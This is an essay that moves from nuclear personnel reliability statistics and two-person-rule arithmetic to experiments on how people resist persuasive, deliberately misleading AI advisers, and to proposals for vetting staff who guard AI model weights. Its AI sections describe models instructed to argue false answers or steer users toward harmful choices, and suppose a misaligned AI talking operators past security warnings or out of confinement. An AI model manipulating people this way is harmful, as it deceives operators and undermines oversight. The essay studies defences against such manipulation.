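| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Commanders removed 66,133 people over the sixteen years, for these reasons.

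| Reason | People removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, convictions or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

None of these categories is specifically for people who give way to pressure or persuasion. A technician who broke a safety rule because a sergeant insisted would probably count as negligent, along with technicians who were careless.

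The removal rate fell in the 1980s, which could mean that people had become more reliable or that commanders had become less strict. Abrams found no evidence of laxer enforcement and attributed most of the decline to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Removals for drug abuse fell sharply, while those for alcohol rose.

The 1990 figure does not support Abrams's further conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. The 1,900 left at different points in the year, and many had lost their certification for a poor attitude or for smoking marijuana. The figure also omits unstable people whom commanders failed to notice. A count of removals cannot show how many unstable people remain, because it rises when commanders search harder as well as when there are more such people to find.

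Similar programmes may count very different things as removals. *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, a report on an Energy Department scheme between 1992 and 2000, found that generally under 5 percent of each year's removals were for conduct that cast doubt on someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most of the other people removed had retired, changed jobs or had their paperwork delayed.

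Many of the people whom the military removes or rejects may also be fit for the job. According to GAO, the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards in early 2016 who had lost certification or failed to get it, and found 2,628 (83 percent) eligible. Some may have been correctly rejected at the time, because of injuries that later healed or on grounds since dropped from the rules, such as working badly after hypnosis. The Air Force was also short of qualified guards, which gave it a reason to be lenient.

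To learn whether commanders' judgments predict anything, the military would need a measure separate from those judgments. It could compare the later records of people whom commanders had nearly rejected with those of people who had passed easily. For many years, its inspectors mainly checked whether the paperwork was in order. Reviews in 2014 found that frequent inspections had left units more focused on preparing for the next inspection than on ensuring reliability. Inspectors have since put more weight on discussing scenarios with staff.

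### Colleagues who kept quiet

Continuous evaluation depends on colleagues, who see far more of a person than the commander does. Two violent incidents involving certified men from one submarine base in Washington State left five people dead and showed how poorly this reliance on colleagues could work.

In January 1989 a certified 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower at the Bangor base. He had talked for weeks about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who had died in Vietnam. A year later a certified technician on a missile submarine killed two crew members, a pawnshop clerk and then himself. Shipmates had known that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors. Abrams notes that Bangor had only 1,024 certified people, and that recent reviews of those involved in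 these and other killings had found no problems.

The young Marine's colleagues said they had kept quiet because he was always "joking around". GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) suggests that such silence was normal. A senior Pentagon official told the auditors that reports from peers rarely helped alert supervisors, and the rules did not then require them.

The auditors also found that the rules barely explained how recent or serious bad behaviour had to be before it disqualified someone. Officials had certified people with convictions for drunk driving. At one site, 6 of the 54 files the auditors read showed that the person had used drugs before joining the military, and one man had admitted to using marijuana 20 to 30 times at school. The files did not record why officials had judged this acceptable. GAO visited only four sites, so its findings do not show how common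 such decisions were.

A draft of new rules would have capped earlier marijuana use at six occasions. The current manual sets no limit and lets the official decide, with medical advice, how much earlier use matters. A fixed limit would make decisions more consistent, but applicants would also learn how much to admit. The manual does keep the duty to report colleagues, which is now a central part of the programme.

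A written duty did not prevent the exam-cheating scandal of January 2014, when the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly knowledge tests. It soon suspended around 90 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. Some had cheated, and others had apparently known about it and told nobody. The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to win promotion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents Happen—They Shouldn’t Lead to Nuclear Disaster* mentions that people have attributed the cheating, and drug use among missile crews, to very high job pressure and low morale.

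This is closer to a test of resistance than anything in the programme's rules. An officer whose friend sent the answers knew the right thing to do. But an officer who refused them would score lower than everyone else, and one who reported the cheating would damage the careers of colleagues who shared long shifts underground. Commanders had certified that all these officers had integrity, but a great many went along with the group.

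The cheating scandal exposed a weakness in peer reporting. Colleagues can fairly easily report one person who behaves oddly, but when most of a unit is doing something wrong, the people who should report it are the ones pressuring others to go along. Cheating in an exam is much less serious than launching a missile, however, and officers who thought the tests pointless may have seen little harm in it.

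### Why the lack of a disaster proves little

Despite many accidents and close calls, nobody has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and no warhead has detonated by accident (Rowan, 2015, *A Perfect Record*). Defenders of the programme can cite this record, but screening may have contributed very little to it.

Abrams explains that even after the authorisation code arrives, four officers in two separate underground capsules must each decide to launch a missile from its silo, and officers in any other capsule in the squadron can send a command to stop the launch. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 unscreened officers would join in an unauthorised launch, and that screening cuts this to 1 in 1,000. If officers decide independently, all four would join in once in 100 million attempts without screening, and once in a trillion with it.

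If 1,000 such groups of four went on duty every day for fifty years, there would be about 18 million chances for an unauthorised launch. Without screening, the expected number of launches would be about 0.18, so the chance of having none would still be about 83 percent. With screening, it would be practically 100 percent. Fifty years without an unauthorised launch would therefore be only about 1.2 times as likely with screening as without it, which is very weak evidence that screening works. Officers who plotted together would be more dangerous than this calculation assumes, but the electronic locks on many weapons would hinder them whether or not they had passed the screening.

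The record contains even less information about resistance to pressure and persuasion. Nobody has published how often a foreign agent, a blackmailer or an impostor has tried to make a certified person misuse a weapon. If such attempts have almost never happened, operators who would have given in have served whole careers without incident.

Less serious failures are more informative because they are more common. Simulator exercises could provide some if instructors mixed in orders that break procedure and recorded which officers noticed and refused. Researchers could then compare those results with the commanders' original judgments.

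### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training with the Air Force to launch nuclear missiles when he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. When it argued at a hearing that a launch officer did not need to know whether the order was lawful, Hering replied that he did because he was a human being.

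Launch officers can check whether an order is authentic by comparing the codes in the message with their own sealed codes. This protects against an impostor but not against a genuine order from a president who is deranged or acting illegally, which was what worried Hering.

The military has serious reasons for wanting officers who don't pause over a launch order. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that retaliation would follow an attack, and an adversary that knew even a few crews were doubtful might conclude that it could risk one. Missiles in silos might also have only minutes before incoming warheads destroyed them. An officer in an underground capsule has no intelligence reports and no way to assess the president's state of mind. Officers who refused whenever they felt uneasy would also take the decision away from the president, whom voters elected to make it.

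Critics answer that American officers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and that this duty is meaningless if nobody may ask how to carry it out. Chatham House, a British research institute, also warns that unquestioning obedience to procedure, combined with overconfidence in early-warning systems, can keep people from using their judgment and lead to unintended escalation. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip twice set off false warnings of a missile attack. According to Abrams, there was no nuclear incident because the officers in the control room correctly judged that the warnings were false.

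The military could reply that those officers had the information to make that judgment and that making it was their job. On this view, the people who assess warnings and advise the president should raise any doubts, and the launch crews should carry out the orders that result. The arrangement is coherent, but it leaves nobody at the end of the chain of command who can stop a president acting against all advice.

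The programme therefore needs people who obey valid orders at once and refuse invalid ones, but selection alone cannot supply them. A lawful order and an unlawful one could reach the capsule as the same kind of correctly coded message. An officer more willing to refuse would then refuse both more often, while a more obedient one would carry out both. Resisting pressure means keeping to the correct action, so officers need some way of knowing which action is correct. Hering was asking for that information, which would have been useful to a conscientious officer who fully intended to launch on a lawful order.

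Removing people who ask questions also affects those who remain, because officers who have learned from Hering's case will keep their doubts to themselves. Commanders will then find out less about how their officers would react to a dubious order. Commanders today could remove someone for a poor attitude, or simply because they had lost confidence in that person. The figures don't show how many of the 10,132 people removed for attitude or motivation had asked awkward questions, and most had probably just disliked the work.

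### The arithmetic of the two-person rule

For the most dangerous steps, the military's two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together, so that safety does not rely on one person's character. An attacker has to get both of them to yield. The rule gives less protection if the two tend to yield on the same occasions.

Let p be the chance that each person yields to an improper order, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. If each person's failure counts as 1 and each refusal as 0, the definition of correlation gives

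ρ = (P(both yield) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

so

P(both yield) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each person yields with probability p = 0.1 and the two fail independently, both yield 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both yield 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7 percent of the time. In that case, when the first person yields, the chance that the second also yields is 37 percent instead of 10 percent.

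| Correlation | Both yield, if each yields 10% of the time | Both yield, if each yields 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |

If the correlation between two people's chances of yielding is 0.3, better screening that halved each person's chance would cut the risk that both yield from 3.7 to 1.7 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 alone would cut the risk nearly as much. Judging by the research on personality tests, reducing the correlation may be easier than improving the screening.

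The two people's failures can correlate even if neither influences the other, because both receive the same order. Suppose that one improper order in ten is very convincing and 59 percent of operators would obey it, while only 4.5 percent would obey each of the other nine. Each operator still obeys about 10 percent of the time overall, but the correlation between the two is about 0.3, even if they decide in separate rooms. Both obey the convincing order about 35 percent of the time. An attacker who can tell which order is convincing will send that one, so 35 percent is a better guide to the danger than the average of 3.7 percent across all ten orders.

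*Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* (Dumas, 2001) describes a false signal that reached many people at once during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an American airbase shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was actually a bear, and raised the alarm at nearby bases. At one of them, a fault set off the signal for nuclear war instead, and pilots began taking nuclear-armed fighters down the runway. The base commander stopped them at the last minute. Having more pilots would not have helped, since they would all have heard the same alarm and had the same good reason to believe it.

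A persuader can produce the same effect by persuading both people, or by winning over one who then reassures the other. A shared culture makes this easier, and so does rank, because a junior officer may treat the senior one's agreement as proof that the order is sound. At Malmstrom, two officers on the same shift could easily both have been involved in the cheating, and neither would then have been much of a check on the other. Dumas argues that groups are sometimes less reliable than individuals, partly because subordinates tend not to report problems to their superiors.

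Adding more people helps less when an order that persuades one officer is also more likely to persuade the others. If four officers each yield 10 percent of the time and fail independently, all four yield once in 10,000 attempts. In a standard model in which the order's persuasiveness varies between occasions (a beta distribution, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two officers), all four yield about 1.2 percent of the time, more than 100 times as often.

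Employers can make two team members less likely to fail together by choosing people from different units and of similar rank, and by having each confirm the order through a separate channel. The Department of Defense manual includes one rule about pairing, which forbids teaming two people who both have only interim certification, granted while their investigations are unfinished. This rule prevents one shared weakness but still allows two fully certified friends from the same crew to form a team.

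Requiring two people also makes it harder to carry out a valid order. If each officer would wrongly refuse a valid order 5 percent of the time, a pair whose refusals were independent would fail to carry it out nearly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for a pair whose refusals correlated at 0.3. Independence protects against improper orders but makes the pair less likely to carry out proper ones, so a military that worries most about launching in time has a reason to prefer crews who think alike.

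## Experiments on who resists a persuasive AI system

Two operators who consult the same AI model will probably get the same argument, and if it is wrong, they may well both make the same mistake. The two-person rule offers little protection against such shared mistakes. AI also changes what an employer needs to predict about each operator. An unknown doctor on the telephone or the sender of a fake email gets one or two chances to influence a stranger. An AI system that writes code or interprets alarms may advise the same operator every working day, have more information than the operator about much of the work, and nearly always be right.

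An operator has to follow a persuasive AI system's good advice and still notice the rare occasion when its advice is wrong or dishonest. Bad advice could come from a simple error, from an attacker who has tampered with the system, or from training that gave the system aims its developers did not intend. In each case the operator would see much the same fluent, patient explanation.

### Five conversations with an adviser

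Four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide the most detailed evidence on how such trust develops. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (the answer is forward). Participants got only about half of the questions right.

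Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, which the table calls feedback.

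| Experiment | Feedback | Switched if adviser had always been right | Switched if it had been right half the time | Switched if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI adviser | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI adviser | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI adviser | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI adviser | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

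The experiments' percentages are not directly comparable because their final questions differed in kind. In the first two, with 123 and 128 students, the last conversation was about a question the student felt unsure of, and about 40 percent might have switched by chance. Persuasion was much harder in the third, with 420 students, because the AI always argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average.

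Some students in the third experiment got only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. Of these students, 17 percent were persuaded, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. The AI's arguments, even when false, therefore persuaded some people who would not have deferred to its recommendation alone.

### Feedback and a good track record

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded about as many people as one that had always been right. People adjusted when they received feedback, which in the third experiment cut the always-wrong adviser's success rate from 48 to 21 percent.

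But feedback also made a reliable adviser more persuasive on the one occasion when it was wrong. With feedback, the adviser that was otherwise always right talked 67 percent of people out of a correct answer, compared with 38 percent without it. An operator whose AI system has been right for months may be in a similar position.

Operators also get uneven feedback. An engineer soon finds out whether an AI's code runs, but may never find out whether its advice to skip a security review was sound.

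Trust in the AI started high and fell when people learned of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and rise as the AI proved itself. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers the figure was 90 percent, but the rise was not statistically significant. A later comparison that better accounted for true claims being easier to defend did find a rise, from 74 to 90 percent.

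Noticing that the adviser was unreliable did not always protect people. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61 percent of them took its answer in the last conversation. They had felt unsure about that question, so a poor adviser may have seemed better than none. They also rated error and deliberate deception as about equally likely reasons for its wrong answers, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. An operator who cannot tell deception from error might correct the AI and carry on working without telling the security team.

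### AI advisers and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some of the 263 people making decisions talked to GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, and others talked to another participant. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the human advisers 65 percent. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the person's existing answer. When the adviser and the person disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83 percent of people and the human advisers persuaded 50 percent.

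A good track record helped the AI but made no significant difference for the humans. That may be because the humans explained themselves badly even when they were right. They were ordinary people recruited online, they often had to defend an answer they had not chosen, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would compare with an intelligence officer who recruits people for a living.

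Other research has not found a general advantage for AI. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (standardised difference 0.02, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Their search ended in May 2025, so it covered older models, and more than half of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Factual questions may also suit language models better than the political and health topics that most of the studies used. Hölbling and colleagues examined whether the model, format or topic explained the differences between studies, but they did not examine personal traits, so their results cannot help an employer decide whom to hire.

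### The susceptibility questionnaire

After each of the first three experiments, participants filled in the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, whose ten parts cover traits such as self-control, attitudes to advertising, and need for cognition (the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking). Jones and colleagues found that the scores predicted little within any single experiment. When they pooled all three, people who scored one standard deviation higher on susceptibility were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the adviser's answer. That corresponds to a validity coefficient of only about 0.08.

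The link came mainly from need for cognition, or how much people enjoy effortful thinking. People who enjoyed it less were easier to persuade, again by 3.9 points per standard deviation. After a correction for testing ten traits, need for cognition still predicted how far people's confidence moved, but its link to whether they switched answers narrowly missed statistical significance. These people may have been easier to persuade because resisting the AI meant reading dense arguments and working out what was wrong with them, which they were less willing to do.

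*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites earlier research that also linked low need for cognition to overreliance on AI. It adds that people with limited time and attention may accept a model's output without checking it, whatever their disposition. A thoughtful operator who is tired at the end of a night shift might therefore do no better than a rested operator who is less thoughtful.

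Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered slightly more questions correctly at the start, but the AI persuaded them as often as the others. Few of the students were real experts, and only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced", so the finding does not show that an AI could mislead a professional physicist about physics as easily as it misled psychology students.

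Being confident in a correct answer did help people resist. The researchers estimated that the AI would persuade 82 percent of people who had the right answer but were 50 percent confident in it, and 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew what too much Valium does, and most of them refused to give the overdose. But an employer can't simply hire confident people, because 45 percent of the answers that students gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

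Other evidence on expertise conflicts with this result. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on AI advice tailored to the user, reports that people who rated their own expertise lower were more susceptible. It also describes a study of deceptive AI arguments in which people who knew less about the topic, or who were less inclined to question their first intuition, were easier to influence. Expertise may help with some topics and not others, and the results would also depend on the range of expertise in each study.

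### Hiring the least susceptible tenth

Suppose that an employer gave this questionnaire to all applicants and hired the tenth who scored as least susceptible. If scores follow a bell curve, the calculation used earlier for the top fifth of scorers puts the people hired about 1.75 standard deviations below the average. Each standard deviation is worth 3.9 points, so the gain is

1.75 × 3.9 ≈ 7 percentage points.

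An AI that persuaded 60 percent of unselected operators would persuade about 53 percent of operators selected this way. To fill ten posts, the employer would have to test 100 applicants, and the AI would then persuade on average 5.3 of the ten people hired instead of 6. Given the margin of error in the estimate of 3.9 points, the gain could be from about 2 to 12 points.

The gain would be smaller in absolute terms if persuasion were rare. If the AI persuaded only 10 percent of unselected operators, the same change in the odds would reduce that to about 7 or 8 percent. Selection also wouldn't help much against an AI that could try every day. If each attempt were independent and had a 60 percent chance of persuading an unselected operator, about 1 percent of unselected operators would hold out through five attempts, compared with about 2 percent of selected ones.

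In the third experiment, telling people whether the always-wrong adviser had been right lowered its success by 27 points, about four times the gain from selection. An employer could also give this feedback to all its current operators.

The questionnaire would probably be less useful with real applicants. The students had no reason to fake their answers, but someone applying to run a reactor would know to disagree with "I would rather do something that requires little thought". The students also filled it in after the conversations, which may have affected their answers, as in the French obedience study. The prediction would be weaker still for an employer that already hires for intelligence or education, because its candidates' scores would vary less (range restriction).

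A more basic problem is that the researchers counted participants as persuaded whether the adviser's answer was true or false. They adjusted for whether the answer was true when estimating the effect of the questionnaire, but did not report whether a low score protected people specifically from false answers. Some of the people who scored as resistant may have been stubborn, resisting true answers as well as false ones.

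### Personality, trust and past experience with AI

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of traits in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One gave neutral advice, one had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a harmful choice, and one had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants imagined choosing a product, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend.

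In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option 42 percent of the time after talking to the AI with a hidden goal, compared with 13 percent after talking to the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the main results give 61 and 28 percent, while the abstract gives 62 and 36. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference. Most participants described the manipulative versions as helpful.

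Traits predicted the outcome only weakly. People with lower self-esteem made worse financial decisions. In the emotional scenarios, people who scored higher on two measures related to reciprocity and persistence made better decisions. People who were more open to new experience or trusted AI more seemed to make worse decisions, but neither result was statistically significant. The researchers measured at least eleven traits and two kinds of decision, so about one result could easily have been significant by chance.

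In the experiment, the AI also received each participant's personality scores so that it could tailor its approach. A link between a trait and a bad decision might therefore reflect how well the AI exploited that trait, rather than how vulnerable people with that trait usually are. The same issue could arise at work, because an AI system could learn a lot about the personality of an operator who uses it every day.

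*Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) reports an older experiment in which players of a quiz game could ask a language model for hints, some of them deliberately misleading. Players accepted a third of the misleading hints. Age, gender and education did not predict who would spot them, and people at a machine learning conference did not do significantly better than visitors to a mathematics event, who were mainly high-school students. The only factor that mattered was the share of truthful hints players had seen during the game. Those who had seen a larger share were worse at detecting false ones, much as feedback about a reliable adviser made people more vulnerable to its one false claim.

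### Results from one subject to another

An employer could test candidates by having an AI try to persuade them of something harmless, but this would work only if people who resist on one subject also tend to resist on others. The largest set of experiments gives some reason to doubt that they do.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a covert goal of pushing them towards one option. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards the researchers asked people to act on their views, for example by giving up part of a small bonus.

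The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's own summary, King (2026) says that success in one domain did not predict success in another. This finding is about the model, not individuals. Researchers would have to test each person on several subjects to learn whether the same people resist on all of them. Even so, the finding means that an employer should not use its staff's responses to advice about vitamins to judge how well they would resist advice about reactor controls.

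Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants about their trust in and understanding of AI, but they mainly compared results across topics, countries and instructions to the model, not across people with different traits. Results from India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. This is a good reason for a multinational company to test its safeguards in each country, but not to prefer applicants of one nationality.

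### Asking an AI to defend its answer

Need for cognition looks useful in an operator because thoughtful people examine an argument before accepting it. But if they examine it by questioning the AI that made it, they give the AI more opportunities to persuade them.

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned the model's recommendation, it produced more statistics to support that recommendation. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions produced still more kinds of persuasive appeal.

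Walsh does not report whether personal traits predicted who gave in. More persuasion from the model is also not proof that more people believed it. In the experiments with an AI adviser, the length of the conversation generally had little or no relationship with whether the adviser succeeded. Still, asking an AI to justify its advice is not an independent check. An operator would do better to consult a manual, a measurement or a colleague who has not read the conversation.

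### Proposals to select and train operators

Some AI safety writers have proposed that only a few designated staff talk to a newly trained model. The company would select people with good mental health, low neuroticism and a calm response to stress, and rescreen them every few months. It might also prefer people with little personal information online, so the model would have less to use in persuading them. These staff would have no access to the model's weights or the company's other systems, and each would work with a partner from a different background.

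The experiments offer little support for the personality criteria. Sabour and colleagues measured emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, but did not report it as a predictor. Screening for mental health may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as the welfare of people who spend all day with a manipulative system. Limiting access is a much stronger proposal because it does not rely on predicting who will resist. If the AI persuades one of these people, they still cannot copy the weights.

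Other proposals include lessons in critical thinking, a half-hour limit on conversations, regular staff rotation, and a weaker AI that paraphrases the stronger one's messages or removes emotional appeals. The evidence on emotional appeals is mixed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that flattered people early in a conversation was more likely to persuade them, but in the DeepMind studies, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. A filter that removed appeals to fear and guilt but let compliments through might therefore remove the less effective tactics. Neither team assigned the tactics at random, so both patterns could have other causes.

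At least one trial of training has been promising. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and then choose the answers people would rate highest. The game also shows how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. An AI then asked them to donate to charity, tried to get money from them without giving a reason, or recommended a hotel.

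People who played the game had 42 percent lower odds of giving in to the AI. If the AI would persuade half of a group without the game, it would persuade about 37 percent of them after it. That drop of about 13 points is larger than the 7 points from hiring the least susceptible tenth, but the tasks were different, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent. Expertise in AI, trust in AI and education did not predict who gave in. People who scored higher on a measure of earlier experience with persuasion were easier to persuade.

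Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the game, so its effect may not last. The benefits of training people to recognise the tactics behind misinformation often start to fade within weeks. The game also seemed to reduce donations to a genuine charity, so it may have made people warier of all requests rather than better at telling good ones from bad. An employer would need to check whether trained operators still accepted sound advice.

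### How hard people are to manipulate

Sceptics doubt that an AI could reliably talk a particular person into doing serious harm. Classic sales techniques, such as getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one, have small average effects, and the most famous demonstration of subliminal advertising was fabricated. A message that works on one person may also annoy another, so a persuader who guesses wrong may alert the target. These sceptics think companies should focus on more practical risks, such as ordinary computer security breaches.

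The experiments support part of this argument. In most studies, AI persuasion has moved people's stated opinions by roughly 5 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Jones and colleagues found shifts of up to 48 points, but on questions such as the helium balloon, where people had little reason to care about the answer. Actions seem harder to change than opinions. In the DeepMind studies, the model changed beliefs in all three domains, but it significantly affected what people did with their own money only in the investment task.

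But, as with phishing, one success may be enough. If an AI had a 1 percent chance of persuading each of 200 operators to do something harmful, and their decisions were independent, it would have about an 87 percent chance of persuading at least one. The AI also might not need to propose anything that sounded harmful. It could persuade an engineer that a security warning was a false alarm, which is closer to the factual questions on which AI advisers did well.

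People have also played informal games in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out. These games are too loosely controlled to show who resists.

### Trained staff, real stakes and months of contact

None of these experiments tested people who operate dangerous systems. Most participants were students or people recruited online. The consultants came closest to trained professionals at work, but their task concerned an invented company and nobody recorded which traits helped them. Operators' knowledge of their own systems should help them recognise a false claim, but they may also have seen an AI system give thousands of correct answers, which could make them less likely to check the next one.

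The stakes were also low. Jones and colleagues did not pay their participants for correct answers, the choices in the trial of manipulative agents were hypothetical, and participants in the DeepMind policy studies could give up at most a bonus of about three dollars or pounds. People might think harder if a mistake could damage a reactor, but they might also lean more heavily on an AI if they had only minutes to decide.

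Participants had five brief conversations with the AI in one sitting, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an operator works with the same system for a year, comes to like it and tells it about problems at home. The researchers also measured each change of mind immediately, so nobody knows how many participants would have changed back by the next morning.

An employer could study this with its own staff, much as in mock phishing. It could occasionally have the AI recommend something wrong where the mistake would do no harm, record who caught it, and tell each person the result. As in a fair test of orders, some of the surprising advice would have to be correct. If operators were no more consistent than the university staff who received mock phishing emails, their records after a year of one planted error a week would correlate about 0.93 with their long-run tendency to catch such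 errors. Operators would also get the feedback that students needed before they stopped trusting an unreliable adviser.

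## How AI companies are being asked to vet their staff

Some employees of AI companies could do great harm by giving in to pressure or persuasion once. Since 2024, researchers and US officials have proposed vetting these employees much as governments vet people who handle secrets. The proposals set out which checks each employee should pass, how often to repeat them, and how closely the company should monitor employees afterwards. They include very little that would show whether an engineer would resist a threat, a generous offer or a persuasive argument.

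### The staff who matter most

The first group is people who can copy a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would pay only the running cost, and could use the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. The company could not get the copy back.

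People who can switch off a model's safeguards could do harm without stealing anything, for example by letting one customer ask for help with a weapon. So could those who approve a model's release. They are probably more likely to be pressured by colleagues, investors or a competitor's launch than by a spy, and a background check isn't designed to predict how they would handle that. RAND recommends that companies with high security needs vet their investors to stop them from applying pressure that would weaken security.

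Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes matching the checks to the harm an employee could do with their access. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, would also face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would get the most thorough vetting.

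Foreign governments pose a threat, though the public evidence is mostly testimony and older cases. At a hearing in July 2026, a former homeland security official said that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at companies with the most advanced models (Defense One, 2026). Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’* covers Senate testimony about a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and used them to build a company. Lyons (2026), of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators about American Superconductor, a maker of wind-turbine software. In 2011 its largest customer, a Chinese company, recruited an American Superconductor employee to hand over the source code. American Superconductor lost over a billion dollars in market value and went from more than 900 employees to under 300.

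### RAND's measures for protecting weights

RAND describes five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Background checks for all employees first appear at level 3, where disloyal staff become part of the threat. Anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems would also be screened extensively every six months. At level 4, people with direct access to the weights would come under a programme comparable to the one for people who handle nuclear weapons. At level 5, senior officials and those who handle sensitive material would get physical protection and counterintelligence support to make them harder to threaten.

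From level 4, companies would also occasionally test their employees' integrity. RAND concedes that it is unclear how well the tests predict behaviour, but says at least some of them deter misconduct. Defenders of the polygraph make a similar argument.

These recommendations rest on published sources and on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and disagreed most about levels 4 and 5. The measures are therefore informed judgments, and nobody has tested whether adopting them reduces thefts.

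RAND also wants to limit how many people a company has to trust. At level 3, at most 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Some of the experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

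A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that each of n people could steal the weights alone, and that each has a chance p of giving way in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gives way is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of giving way, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent among 100 people and 18 percent among 20. To reach 18 percent with 100 people, vetting would have to cut each person's chance to about 0.2 percent. In the bell-curve model used earlier for Milgram's experiment, a test that correlated 0.3 with resistance could achieve this if the company chose only the top fifth of scorers. So a modest test could in theory help a great deal when giving way is rare. But nobody has shown that any test predicts resistance that well among AI staff, and the company would have to turn away four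 in five candidates. Limiting access to 20 people avoids both problems, although an attacker could then concentrate on fewer people.

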